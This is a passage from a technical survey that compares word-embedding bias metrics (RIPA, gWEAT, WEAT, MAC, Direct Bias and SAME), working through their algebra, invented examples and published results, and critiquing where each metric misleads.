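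Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association, or RIPA:

RIPA(w) = w · b

Here b is a bias direction of length 1, which comes from one pair of group words or from the first principal component of several pairs' differences. RIPA doesn't scale w to length 1. For a skip-gram embedding that reproduced the text's statistics perfectly, the score for one pair would be a constant times

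log( p(w | x) / p(w | y) )

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. The score is then zero for an unbiased word, however frequent x and y are.

This link to word counts lets researchers separate bias in the text from bias that training adds. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared the size of each word's RIPA score with the size predicted from the counts:

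| Type of word | Number of words | Predicted from text | Measured in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral, chosen at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training left random words about as gendered as before but nearly doubled the average for stereotyped words. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female. According to the researchers, this happens because vectors also reflect indirect similarity, so "nurse" moves closer to "woman" if both words often appear near the same other words. The exact figures are less certain because the prediction depends on two estimated constants.

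RIPA's range depends on the length of the word vector w, so a frequent word can score higher than a rare one that points in the same direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the choice of word pair to have a negligible effect if the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. Zhang and colleagues found that in practice the pairs differ enough to change the sign of the score for "surgeon".

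RIPA also has no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend this by arguing that the reliability of an association depends on how often the words occur together, which the vectors don't record. This is a fair criticism of how people read WEAT's p-values, because the permutation test shows whether the division into X and Y matters for the given vectors, but not whether the vectors are reliable.

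### More than two groups

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, extended WEAT's test statistic to any number of groups, and later papers call the result gWEAT. Each group i has a list of names and its own list of associated words. If x̄ᵢ and āᵢ are the averages of those two lists, with every vector scaled to length 1, and μ is the average of all the x̄ᵢ, the score for two or more groups simplifies to

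g = Σᵢ (x̄ᵢ − μ) · āᵢ

For two groups with the same number of names, g is half of WEAT's numerator. It isn't divided by a standard deviation, so it isn't limited to the range from −2 to 2, and it depends on how far apart a model places the groups. Unlike SAME, g requires a hypothesis about which words go with which group. Swinger and colleagues show that g can be high because groups are close to their own words, far from the other groups' words, or both.

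### Whitening the vectors first

The common component that many language models' vectors share would not affect d if it shrank every per-word score equally, but in practice it shrinks some scores more than others. Ono and colleagues therefore propose whitening the vectors before running WEAT. They estimate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ from up to 100,000 vectors for ordinary text, and replace each word vector x with

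z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

This removes the common component and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Of all the transformations that do this, theirs moves the vectors least on average.

They ran Caliskan's ten tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 48 kept their status as significant or not at the 0.05 level, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Some of the largest changes were:

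| Model | Test | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | Mental and physical disease, permanence | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| BERT | Science and arts, gender | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| BERT | 32 names per group, pleasantness | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| GloVe | 32 names per group, pleasantness | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| word2vec | Maths and arts, gender | 0.97 | 0.09 |
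| SimCSE-RoBERTa | Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.47 | 0.15 |

The case for whitening is strongest for GPT-2. Before whitening, its vectors associated weapons with pleasantness more strongly than they did musical instruments, which is hard to believe of a model trained on human text. Whitening also made its cosines better at predicting human ratings of word similarity, raising the rank correlation on one standard benchmark from 0.26 to 0.62.

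The case is weaker for other models. Word2vec had almost no common component to remove, and its correlation on the same benchmark fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66, but three of its ten results lost significance, including both tests of gender with maths, science and arts. In SimCSE-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa whose training spreads sentence vectors apart, whitening erased the preference for instruments over weapons. If the absence of that preference in GPT-2 reflects distorted geometry, its disappearance here suggests that whitening can distort vectors too. This may be because whitening magnifies directions in which the vectors hardly vary, some of which may be mostly noise.

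Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from the tests of racial bias in names. Ono and colleagues warn against citing such cases as proof that models are less biased than previously thought, since whitening also revealed associations that did not appear in the raw vectors. They recommend publishing both sets of results. They did not test how much the outcome depends on the text used to estimate μ and Σ, so a full report would also name that text.

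## MAC: average distance without a contrast

WEAT measures how much closer a word is to one group than to another. MAC, which Manzini and colleagues based on WEAT, leaves out the comparison and measures only how close the words are.

### The definition

MAC takes one list T of group words and n lists A₁, …, Aₙ of neutral words that should not be associated with them. The neutral words come from stereotypes. For religion, T has 15 words, such as "church", "rabbi" and "quran", and each religion has its own list of stereotype words, such as "greedy" for Jews, "judgemental" for Christians and "violent" for Muslims. For a group word t and a list Aⱼ, let

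S(t, Aⱼ) = the average of 1 − cos(t, a) over every word a in Aⱼ

MAC is the average of S over all group words and all lists:

MAC(T, A) = (1/(n|T|)) Σ_t Σⱼ S(t, Aⱼ)

Suppose "mosque" has cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with the two words on one list, and 0.0 and 0.2 with the two words on another. Then S is 0.8 for the first list and 0.9 for the second, and MAC for "mosque" is 0.85.

MAC stands for "mean average cosine similarity", but the formula averages cosine distances. It therefore runs from 0, when all the vectors point the same way, to 2, when every group word points in the opposite direction to every stereotype word. A value of 1 means the average cosine is zero. Manzini and colleagues interpret a move towards 1 as a reduction in bias.

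The documentation of WEFE, a Python library of bias measures, repeats the confusion by describing MAC as an average of cosine similarities while saying that values closer to 1 mean less bias. Anyone who followed this description literally would calculate 0.141 instead of a MAC of 0.859 and read it as severe bias.

### Results on Reddit vectors

Manzini and colleagues scored their Reddit word2vec embedding before and after two kinds of debiasing. Hard debiasing removes the bias-subspace component from neutral words and makes group words symmetric around it. Soft debiasing learns one linear transformation of the embedding, optimized to preserve the inner products between words while shrinking the neutral words' projections onto the bias subspace. A parameter λ, here 0.2, sets the balance between these two aims.

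| Groups | Before | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 (p = 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 0.747 (p = 1.7 × 10⁻¹²) |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 (p = 0.030) | 0.985 (p = 6.2 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶) | 0.894 (p = 0.007) |

Every score moved towards 1, and Manzini and colleagues conclude that their method decreases bias. The p-values come from a paired t-test that compares the averages that make up MAC before and after debiasing. A low p-value is evidence that debiasing shifted the distances, but not that the original distances reflected a bias.

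The test also treats the averages as independent. For religion there are 45, one for each pairing of a group word with one of three lists, but they all come from the same 15 group words and 11 stereotype words, so the p-values probably understate the uncertainty.

The p-value for religion after hard debiasing is 1.469 × 10⁻⁶ in the preprint, but Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) reprint it as 3.006 × 10⁻⁷ in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*. The two figures may come from different versions, since Manzini and colleagues revised the preprint in May and July 2019, before and after the June conference that published the paper. The religion scores are the same in both sources, and both p-values are tiny.

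### The component that MAC measures

Take one pair of group words with vectors a and b of length 1, and a neutral word w, also of length 1. Then

MAC = ½ [(1 − w · a) + (1 − w · b)] = 1 − ½ w · (a + b)

so MAC depends only on the component of w along a + b. For the same pair, Direct Bias uses the direction a − b. These two directions are at right angles, because

(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² = 0

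The direction a + b represents what the two group words have in common, while a − b represents what separates them. MAC measures only a + b, but hard debiasing acts on a − b, so any change it makes to MAC is a side effect of rescaling and repositioning the vectors.

For example, given the invented vectors for "woman" and "man", clerk = (0, 1) is equally close to both, and typist = (−1, 0) points exactly along the bias direction.

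| Word | cos with woman | cos with man | Difference | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clerk | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| nurse | 0.936 | 0.600 | 0.336 | 0.232 |
| engineer | 0.600 | 0.936 | −0.336 | 0.232 |
| typist | 0.600 | −0.600 | 1.200 | 1.000 |

If values closer to 1 mean less bias, MAC ranks these words backwards. Clerk has no lean but gets the worst score, while typist leans as far as a word can and gets a perfect one. The reversal is exact only because the example has two dimensions, so a vector with less of one component must have more of the other. With hundreds of dimensions, the two components can vary independently, and MAC gives no information about which way a word leans or how far.

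The same algebra works for whole lists. If t̂ is the average of the group words' vectors after scaling each to length 1, and m is the average of the stereotype lists' averages, computed in the same way, then

MAC = 1 − t̂ · m

Any component that all the vectors share adds to t̂ · m and lowers MAC. Adding the earlier common component, (0, 15), to woman, man and nurse lowers nurse's MAC from 0.232 to 0.028.

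This makes MAC especially misleading for comparing models. Based on the average cosines Ono and colleagues found between random vectors, lists of random words would have a MAC of about 0.94 in word2vec and 0.003 in GPT-2. By Manzini's reading, GPT-2 would be almost as biased as possible, whatever words were on the lists.

### Two counterexamples and a reversed theorem

Schröder and colleagues show that MAC can miss a bias and can also indicate one that isn't there. In their first case, "she" and "he" point in opposite directions. Any word's cosines with the two then cancel, so "secretary" has a MAC of exactly 1 even if it lies much closer to "she". In their second case, "secretary" lies halfway between "she" and "he", which are an angle θ apart. It is unbiased, but its MAC is 1 − cos(θ/2), which is below 1 unless θ is 180 degrees.

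The first case doesn't require opposite vectors, since any word at right angles to a + b has a MAC of 1. In the table above, "typist" scores 1 even though "woman" and "man" are only 74 degrees apart. In the Google News embedding, "she" and "he" are also far from opposite, with a cosine of 0.61. A word halfway between two vectors with that cosine has a MAC of 0.10, so the second case is also easy to reproduce with realistic numbers.

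Schröder and colleagues also prove that MAC detects neither skew nor stereotype. When the vectors for "she" and "he" point in opposite directions, MAC is 1 whether "secretary" and "engineer" lean towards different genders or the same one. Schröder and colleagues "strongly argue against using the MAC score at all".

In their first draft, they did credit MAC with one good property, that its scores are comparable between models, meaning that the highest and lowest possible scores don't depend on the group words. In their proof, they noted that if there are fewer group words than dimensions, some vectors are at right angles to all of them, and claimed that these vectors reach an extreme of the scale. These vectors actually score 1, which is the middle of the scale.

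A later draft reversed the claim, and the algebra supports the reversal. For a single neutral word w of length 1, MAC is 1 − w · â, where â is the average of the group vectors. The product w · â can be anything from −‖â‖ to ‖â‖, so MAC runs from 1 − ‖â‖ to 1 + ‖â‖. For one pair of group words with cosine ρ,

‖â‖ = √((1 + ρ)/2)

The possible scores therefore run from 0.10 to 1.90 when ρ is 0.61, but only from 0.29 to 1.71 when the group words are at right angles. When the group words point in opposite directions, every word scores 1. Because the range depends on the group words, the scores do not meet the definition of comparability.

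### Mixing up the stereotypes

MAC doesn't check whether each group is close to its own stereotype words, which one would expect a measure of stereotypes about several groups to do. As Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak point out, the distance from "quran" to "greedy" counts as much as the distance from "jew" to "greedy", although only the second pair matches the stereotype. Dividing the stereotype words into lists by group affects only their weights. For religion, the Christian list has three words and the other two have four each, so each word in the Christian list counts for slightly more.

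Three invented embeddings, each with three religions and three stereotype lists, show how much MAC misses. The last column gives gWEAT, which extends WEAT to several groups.

| Average cosine with own list | Average cosine with other lists | MAC | gWEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.86 | −0.48 |

The first embedding has strong stereotypes, the second has none, and the third has the opposite of the expected ones. MAC is 0.86 for all three, about the same as Manzini's score for religion. gWEAT distinguishes them because it sums each group's average cosine with its own list, then subtracts the number of groups times the overall average cosine. MAC depends only on that overall average, since it equals 1 minus the average.

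The individual distances in the Reddit embedding are just as mixed. "Muslim" is 0.52 from "uneducated", which is on the Muslim list, but only 0.45 from "conservative", which is on the Christian list. "Rabbi" is 1.03 from "greedy", slightly further than unrelated words would be in theory, and "bible" is 1.22 from "cheap".

### The missing control words

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also ask why a MAC of 0.859 should count as bias. It corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.141, which is small. Manzini and colleagues compare it with 1, the ideal distance for unrelated words, but they don't measure how far their group words are from ordinary words in the same embedding.

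To find out, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added two control lists, one of neutral words such as "ballpark", "hamburger" and "pencils", and one of human attributes that aren't stereotypes. In the Reddit embedding, 56% of the cosines between religion words and neutral words were between −0.141 and 0.141, as were 55% of those between religion words and human attributes. So more than four in ten cosines with harmless words were larger in size than the average that Manzini and colleagues set out to reduce.

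Cosines with stereotype words were somewhat more extreme. Only 35% of those between religion words and their own stereotypes fell within the same limits, and 43% of those between religion words and other religions' stereotypes. A measure could detect this difference, but a comparison with control words shows it more clearly than a comparison with 1.

Control words matter even more for gender, where most of the low original MAC of 0.623 comes from the shared direction a + b, even though the score looks like strong evidence of bias. In the Reddit embedding, gender words were about 0.6 from the occupations on Manzini's lists and about 0.9 from both kinds of control word, but they were about as close to occupations stereotyped for the opposite gender as to those stereotyped for their own. Gender words are probably close to occupations in general because words such as "father" and "daughter" refer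 to people, as do "lawyer" and "nurse".

### Averages and uncertainty

Their third objection is that averaging discards information about uncertainty. An average doesn't show how many distances went into it or how much they varied, so a test that treats averages as raw data can understate the uncertainty in its result. Azarpanah and Farhadloo (2021) note in *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings* that most indicators of bias in embeddings are averages based on cosine similarity, so this concern applies well beyond MAC.

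Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak illustrate the problem with a simulation of WEAT and argue that the conclusion also applies to MAC. They drew random cosines for two lists of eight words, with no difference between the lists, and repeated this 10,000 times. They report that about 38% of the runs gave an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27, the value in their example. That percentage is hard to reconcile with the standard deviation of chance effect sizes for lists of eight words. The standard deviation is 0.52, so only about 1% of values should fall beyond 1.27 in either direction.

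The simulation is therefore weak evidence that WEAT often finds large effects by chance. The objection is stronger against MAC's t-test, because its averages reuse the same few words.

### A Bayesian alternative

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose modelling every individual distance instead of averaging first. For each group word, their model estimates the average distance to four kinds of words: stereotypes of its own group, stereotypes of other groups, human attributes and neutral words. If the embedding contains the stereotype, the first distance should be the smallest.

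The model is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates averages for single words and for all the words together at the same time. It assumes, for example, that the distances of "rabbi", "mosque" and the other group words to their own stereotypes vary around a common average. This pulls the estimate for a word with little data towards the average for the rest. The model starts from the assumption that the overall averages are near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The results are ranges of plausible values, each the narrowest interval that contains 89% of the probability.

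They applied the model to Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors, using Manzini's lists and two of WEAT's:

| Lists | Embeddings | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | All three | Own stereotypes no closer than other groups' |
| Race | Google News, GloVe | Own stereotypes no closer than other groups' |
| Race | Reddit | Both kinds of stereotype closer than control words, with no clear difference between them |
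| Gender | Google News, GloVe | Own and opposite stereotypes at similar distances, both much closer than neutral words |
| Flowers and insects | All three | Associated words slightly closer |
| Maths and arts | Reddit | No systematic differences |

Results for individual words varied widely. The attributes closest to "muslim" tended to be stereotypes about Muslims, while those closest to "priest" were harmless human attributes. Debiasing the Reddit vectors moved most of the religion distances towards 1, including those to human attributes, which needed no correction, but left the relative distances for "muslim" unchanged. MAC's rise for religion therefore does not show that debiasing improved "muslim", the word that most needed it.

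Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that the usual short word lists give no strong reason to claim systematic bias. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the embeddings are unbiased, because with only three or four stereotype words per religion, the intervals are wide enough to hide a real difference. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also judged differences mostly by whether the intervals overlap, which they admit is crude. Their model has no separate term for each stereotype word, so it treats the distances from "conservative" to fifteen group words as independent, although they all use the same vector for "conservative".

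### Uses for MAC

MAC's main advantage is that it is easy to apply. It accepts any number of groups, and the lists can have different lengths. It needs no matched pairs such as {she, he}, and users don't have to choose a number of principal components, as Direct Bias requires for more than two groups. According to Schröder and colleagues, most researchers who use MAC do so for problems with several groups, where the original WEAT doesn't apply.

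The averages S(t, Aⱼ) are more useful than the final score. For three religions, averaging them within each religion gives a three-by-three table of distances between religions and stereotype lists. The table shows which stereotypes are close to which religion, and adding a column for control words shows what distance to expect without a stereotype. Apart from the control words, the table needs no more data than MAC, and it keeps the contrasts that the final average removes.

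## Where the three scores disagree on the same vectors

Direct Bias, WEAT and MAC all start from the cosines between neutral words and group words, but one can be at its "no bias" value while another is close to its maximum on the same vectors. They disagree because they differ in which direction they use, how they scale the result and how they combine the words on a list.

### One pair of group words

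The scores are most alike when there is only one pair of group words, a and b. If both have length 1, the earlier algebra for WEAT's per-word score s(w) and the bias direction g gives

|cos(w, g)| = |s(w)| / ‖a − b‖

For a single word, Direct Bias with c = 1 is the absolute value of the WEAT score divided by a constant, so both rank words by strength in the same order. MAC uses the same two cosines but averages them instead of subtracting one from the other.

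With more group words and whole lists of neutral words, the scores differ in these ways:

| Choice | Direct Bias | WEAT | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | First principal component of the centred group words | Difference between the two group averages | Average of all the group words |
| Scale | Gives the direction length 1 | Divides by the standard deviation of the per-word scores | Leaves the result as it is |
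| Combination | Averages absolute values | Subtracts one list's average from the other's | Averages all the distances |

WEAT is better described as narrower than Direct Bias, because it measures only differences between the two lists into which the researcher divides the neutral words. Responsibly's documentation suggests that WEAT is deeper because it compares two directions where Direct Bias has only one, but the second direction comes from the researcher's division.

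Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the frequency error they found in WEAT can also make Direct Bias overstate an association. If both scores indicate a bias, both may reflect the same difference in word frequency, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Four cases

Let he = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and she = (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Both have length 1, and their difference is (1.2, 0, 0), so g = (1, 0, 0). Their average is (0, 0.8, 0).

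Each case has two lists, X and Y, with two neutral words each, and every neutral word has length 1. Call a word's first two coordinates x and y. Its cosine with g is x, its WEAT per-word score is 1.2x, and its average cosine with "he" and "she" is 0.8y. The scores for the lists are then

Direct Bias = average of |x|

WEAT = (average of x over X − average of x over Y) / (standard deviation of x)

MAC = 1 − 0.8 × (average of y)

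The factor 1.2 cancels in WEAT. The third coordinate represents everything about a word that is unrelated to "he" or "she", and it affects the scores only by bringing each word vector's length up to 1.

| Case | x in list X | x in list Y | y | Direct Bias | WEAT | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opposed | 0.28, 0.6 | −0.28, −0.6 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 2. One-sided | 0.28, 0.6 | 0.28, 0.6 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |
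| 3. Faint | 0.028, 0.06 | −0.028, −0.06 | 0 | 0.044 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 4. Balanced | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | undefined | 0.52 |

In the opposed case, the words in X lean towards "he" and those in Y towards "she". Direct Bias is the average absolute value of x, (0.28 + 0.6 + 0.28 + 0.6)/4 = 0.44. For WEAT, the lists average 0.44 and −0.44, a difference of 0.88. Dividing this by the standard deviation, √((0.28² + 0.6²)/2) = 0.468, gives a score of 1.88. Both scores indicate a clear bias, but MAC is 1, its value for no bias, because each word's cosines with "he" and "she" cancel out.

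In the one-sided case, all four words lean towards "he". If they were occupations, the embedding would associate all four with men. Direct Bias is still 0.44 because it ignores signs. WEAT is zero because both lists average 0.44, although no word is neutral. WEAT alone would miss the bias, and Direct Bias alone could not distinguish this case from the opposed one.

The faint case is the opposed case with every x divided by ten. Direct Bias falls tenfold to 0.044, about the score for words with random directions in a 300-dimensional embedding. WEAT stays at 1.88 because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor.

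Ethayarajh and colleagues give a real example of this insensitivity to size. They compared "dog" with "cat", first using "masculine" and "feminine" as the group words and then "womanly" and "manly". The difference in association fell from 0.063 to 0.001, but the effect size was 2.0 both times. This is an extreme case, because with one word per list the effect size can only be 2 or −2.

A high WEAT value for faint leanings isn't necessarily a mistake. If 25 words all lean one way and 25 others all lean the other way, chance is a very unlikely explanation, however small the leanings are. WEAT is good at detecting this consistency. Direct Bias is more relevant to whether such small leanings matter to anyone who uses the embedding.

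In the balanced case, every word is equally close to "he" and "she", so there is no bias. Direct Bias is correctly zero, and WEAT is undefined (0/0). MAC is 0.52, by far its worst value in the table, because every word has a cosine of 0.48 with both group words. Someone reading MAC in the usual way would conclude that this is the only biased case in the table, when it is actually the only unbiased one.

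### Regrouping the same words

WEAT can also change when a researcher sorts the same words into different lists. The one-sided case has two words with x = 0.6 and two with x = 0.28. If X gets both of the stronger words and Y both of the weaker ones, the difference between the lists is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so WEAT rises from 0 to its maximum of 2, even though all four words still lean towards "he". In the opposed case, pairing 0.6 with −0.6 in one list and 0.28 with −0.28 in the other lowers WEAT from 1.88 to 0. Direct Bias and MAC don't change, because they don't depend on how the neutral words are divided (as long as MAC's lists are equally long).

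A high WEAT value therefore describes a particular division of the words. That's fine if the division comes from a published study or human ratings, as in Caliskan and colleagues' tests, but researchers who choose the lists after looking at the vectors can get almost any value they like.

In a 2021 preprint, Schröder and colleagues tested BERT with {footballer, bishop} as X and {hairdresser, sociologist} as Y, and the effect size was 1.73. When they replaced "bishop" with "lawmaker" and "sociologist" with "nurse", which they describe as more strongly stereotyped, the effect size fell to 0.00002.

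These numbers do not fit the description. If both words in X lean further towards men than both words in Y, the effect size for lists of two is at least 1.15, or 1 if the standard deviation divides by three instead of four. A value near zero means the two lists had almost the same average leaning, so either one of the words leaned the unexpected way or the calculation was wrong. Their general point still holds, because the invented cases show the same instability and don't have this problem, and their 2024 paper uses job titles in DistilBERT instead.

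### Comparability and trustworthiness

Schröder and colleagues set two requirements for judging the scores more systematically. Here b(W, A) is a score's value on a list W of neutral words with group words A.

They call a score magnitude-comparable if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the group words. For lists of a fixed length,

max over W of b(W, A) = b_max and min over W of b(W, A) = b_min, for every A

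WEAT's per-word score does not meet this requirement, because its range depends on how far apart the groups are in a model. In the example above, the distance between "he" and "she" limits the score to between −1.2 and 1.2.

They call a score unbiased-trustworthy if it takes its "no bias" value b₀ when every word is equally close to all the groups, and at no other time:

b(W, A) = b₀ if and only if s(w, Aᵢ) = s(w, Aⱼ) for every word w in W and every pair of groups i and j

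Here s is the average cosine with a group's words, and b₀ is 0 for Direct Bias and WEAT and 1 for MAC. A score breaks this rule if it misses a bias or indicates one that isn't there. WEAT misses the bias in the one-sided case and is undefined in the balanced one. MAC misses the bias in the opposed, one-sided and faint cases, and indicates a bias that isn't there in the balanced case.

A later draft of Schröder's preprint adds two further properties. A score is sensitive to skew if it always differs from b₀ when the words are closer to one group on average. It is sensitive to stereotype if it always differs from b₀ when two words lean by different amounts, which is looser than stereotype in the narrow sense. These are the draft's conclusions, including those for SAME, the score that replaces the principal component with a difference between group averages:

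| Score | One word: comparable | One word: trustworthy | List: comparable | List: trustworthy | List: sensitive to skew | List: sensitive to stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Bias | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| WEAT | no | yes | yes | no | no | only if the lists match the stereotype |
| MAC | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| SAME | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The row for Direct Bias looks worse than its results in the four cases, where it was zero only for the balanced words. The difference comes from the number of word pairs, since with one pair Direct Bias is the same as SAME and meets every requirement. Its failures all come from the earlier counterexample with two pairs, where the first principal component was at right angles to the average difference between the groups. In that counterexample, a word could be closer to one group in both pairs and still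 score zero. Direct Bias is therefore zero for a list of such words, which is skewed, and for a list that also contains their mirror images, which has a stereotype.

How serious these failures are therefore depends on the word pairs. If the vector differences within the pairs point in similar directions, Direct Bias will behave almost like SAME.

WEAT's entry for stereotype is conditional because the researcher has to guess the stereotype correctly. The draft proves that the effect size can't be zero if every word in X leans further towards the first group than every word in Y. Otherwise it can be zero. For example, if the words' leanings are 0.6 and −0.6 in one list and 0.28 and −0.28 in the other, both lists average zero, so the effect size is zero too.

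The draft's proof that WEAT is insensitive to skew has a gap. It uses one word in each list, both with the same non-zero leaning, and concludes that the effect size is zero. But two equal scores have a standard deviation of zero, so the effect size is 0/0, which the draft elsewhere calls undefined. The one-sided case closes the gap. Its words lean towards "he" by 0.44 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the effect size is defined and equals zero. The draft's proof that WEAT is not trustworthy already uses two lists with matching pairs of scores, and making all of those scores positive is enough to prove the claim about skew.

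The proof that Direct Bias is comparable has a smaller gap. It shows that the score always lies between 0 and 1, but the definition also requires that the score can reach both 0 and 1 for any group words. It can, since for any c above zero, a word parallel to g scores 1 and a word at right angles to g scores 0.

### Limits of the two requirements

Even when a score has a fixed range, the same value can mean different things in different models. In the opposed case, adding the common component (0, 3, 0) to "he", "she" and all four neutral words doesn't change the differences between the vectors, but it gives every neutral word a length of √10, about 3.16.

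| | Direct Bias | WEAT | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed case | 0.44 | 1.88 | 1 |
| With the common component | 0.14 | 1.88 | 0.06 |

Direct Bias falls by more than two thirds from the first row to the second, although its range is the same in both. Someone who compared the two sets of vectors as if they were two models would conclude from Direct Bias that the second was much less biased, while MAC would suggest the opposite.

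WEAT stays the same here only because the common component shrinks all four per-word scores equally. In real models, removing such components can change WEAT. When Ono and colleagues did this by whitening the vectors of seven models, 29 of 70 WEAT results either changed significance or moved by more than 0.5. In GPT-2, the effect size went from −0.58 to 0.69 for maths, arts and gender, and from −0.54 to 0.81 for science, arts and gender. None of these four values was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence about GPT-2's associations. But they all lie within the same fixed range of −2 to 2, and a ranking of models by effect size would have placed GPT-2 quite differently before and after whitening.

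The problem can arise even between two versions of one model. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compares language models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. It argues that cosine-based scores from the two versions are not directly comparable because fine-tuning reshapes the space, so a change in the score may come from the new geometry rather than from a change in bias.

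If fine-tuning only rotated the space, every cosine would stay the same, and so would all the scores in this section. Other changes, such as shifting all the vectors or stretching the space in some directions, can change the cosines. Jeliński and colleagues replace each sentence's vector with a list of its cosines with 1,000 fixed sentences and measure distances between those lists. On two of three benchmarks, this method was better than a plain cosine score at identifying the versions whose bias had increased, for all three model families they tested. The result supports their warning about plain cosines, but their lists also consist of cosines, and a large common component would make those more similar too.

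Trustworthiness has a different weakness, since it concerns only one value of the score. One very slightly biased word makes a list biased, so practically every real list is biased. The requirement doesn't restrict how a score treats one biased list compared with another.

The criteria for being comparable, trustworthy and sensitive to both skew and stereotype can be easy to meet. Direct Bias meets them all with c = 0 and one word pair, even though it then equals 1 for almost any list of real words.

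The 2024 paper correctly describes its condition on the range as necessary for comparing models. The earlier draft concludes that SAME can be compared between models because it meets the requirements, but that doesn't follow. In the example with the common component, SAME gives the same values as Direct Bias, so it also falls from 0.44 to 0.14.

Two additions would make the requirements more useful. The first is that the score should rise when every word leans further in the direction it already leans. Direct Bias with c = 1 meets this requirement for a fixed g, but WEAT does not, as the opposed and faint cases show.

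The other is a tolerance, meaning that a score close to b₀ should guarantee that every word is close to neutral. Direct Bias guarantees this only for short lists. If n words have a Direct Bias of 0.01 with c = 1, no cosine can be larger than 0.01n. That limit is 0.04 for four words, but it is 3.27 for the 327 occupations Bolukbasi and colleagues used, which rules out nothing because a cosine can't exceed 1. Reporting the largest absolute cosine along with the average would solve this.

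### Matching the score to the question

Direct Bias is suited to measuring how strongly the words on one list line up with the difference between groups, whichever way they lean. We can check whether they lean in opposite directions by subtracting the absolute value of the signed average from Direct Bias with c = 1. This gives 0.44 − 0 = 0.44 in the opposed case and 0.44 − 0.44 = 0 in the one-sided case. The result is zero exactly when no two words lean in opposite directions, so it detects stereotype in the narrow sense.

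Schröder's preprint proposes separate scores for skew and stereotype, based on the average and the standard deviation of the words' signed SAME scores. With one word pair they have a simple relation to Direct Bias with c = 2:

average of x² = (average of x)² + (standard deviation of x)²

With c = 2, the opposed and one-sided cases both have a Direct Bias of 0.219. In the opposed case, all of it comes from the square of the standard deviation, 0.468. In the one-sided case, 0.194 comes from the square of the average, 0.44, and 0.026 from the square of the standard deviation, 0.16. The average and standard deviation together distinguish all four cases, which none of the three original scores can do alone.

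Two details in the preprint need correcting before anyone uses its skew and stereotype scores. The stereotype formula divides by the number of words outside the square root, which gives the standard deviation divided by √n and makes long lists look less stereotyped than short ones. The two scores also need to be used together, although the preprint's table marks both as trustworthy. The skew score is zero in the opposed case, where every word is biased, and the stereotype score is zero whenever all words lean equally far the same way.

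WEAT suits a hypothesis fixed in advance, such as that maths words lean further towards men than arts words do. The difference between the two lists' average leanings measures the gap between them, and the effect size measures that gap relative to the spread of their words. Neither shows whether maths words lean towards men at all, so researchers should also report the two averages separately.

MAC suits questions about closeness in general, such as whether words for religions and words for crime appear in similar contexts, as long as the researcher also measures the distance to control words.

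## How the scores fare against known bias and downstream behaviour

Algebra shows which features of the vectors a score responds to, but not whether those features reflect what a model has learnt or how it behaves. One way to check is to compare the score with associations known to be in the model's training data. Another is to measure how differently a system built on the vectors treats different groups, and see whether the score rises and falls with that difference.

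The first check is useful only if models' bias comes from such associations. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of almost 200 million people in a collection of captioned web images and counted how often men and women appeared with particular terms in the captions. A straight-line fit on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion, two image models trained on the collection. They didn't test the scores discussed here, but their result suggests counts from the training data are a reasonable benchmark for gender bias.

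### Repeatability and agreement

A score also has to give similar results when researchers repeat the measurement. Du and colleagues tested this with skip-gram and GloVe embeddings of Wikipedia articles and two Reddit forums, using 23 gender pairs and three scoring rules. The first rule subtracts a word's cosine with the female word from its cosine with the male word. The second is RIPA. The third subtracts the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours that lean female from the share that lean male.

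Du and colleagues label the first rule "DB/WA", for Direct Bias and word association, but it takes one pair at a time and uses no principal component. It is WEAT's per-word score with one word per group. Their results therefore provide little evidence about Direct Bias with a pooled direction.

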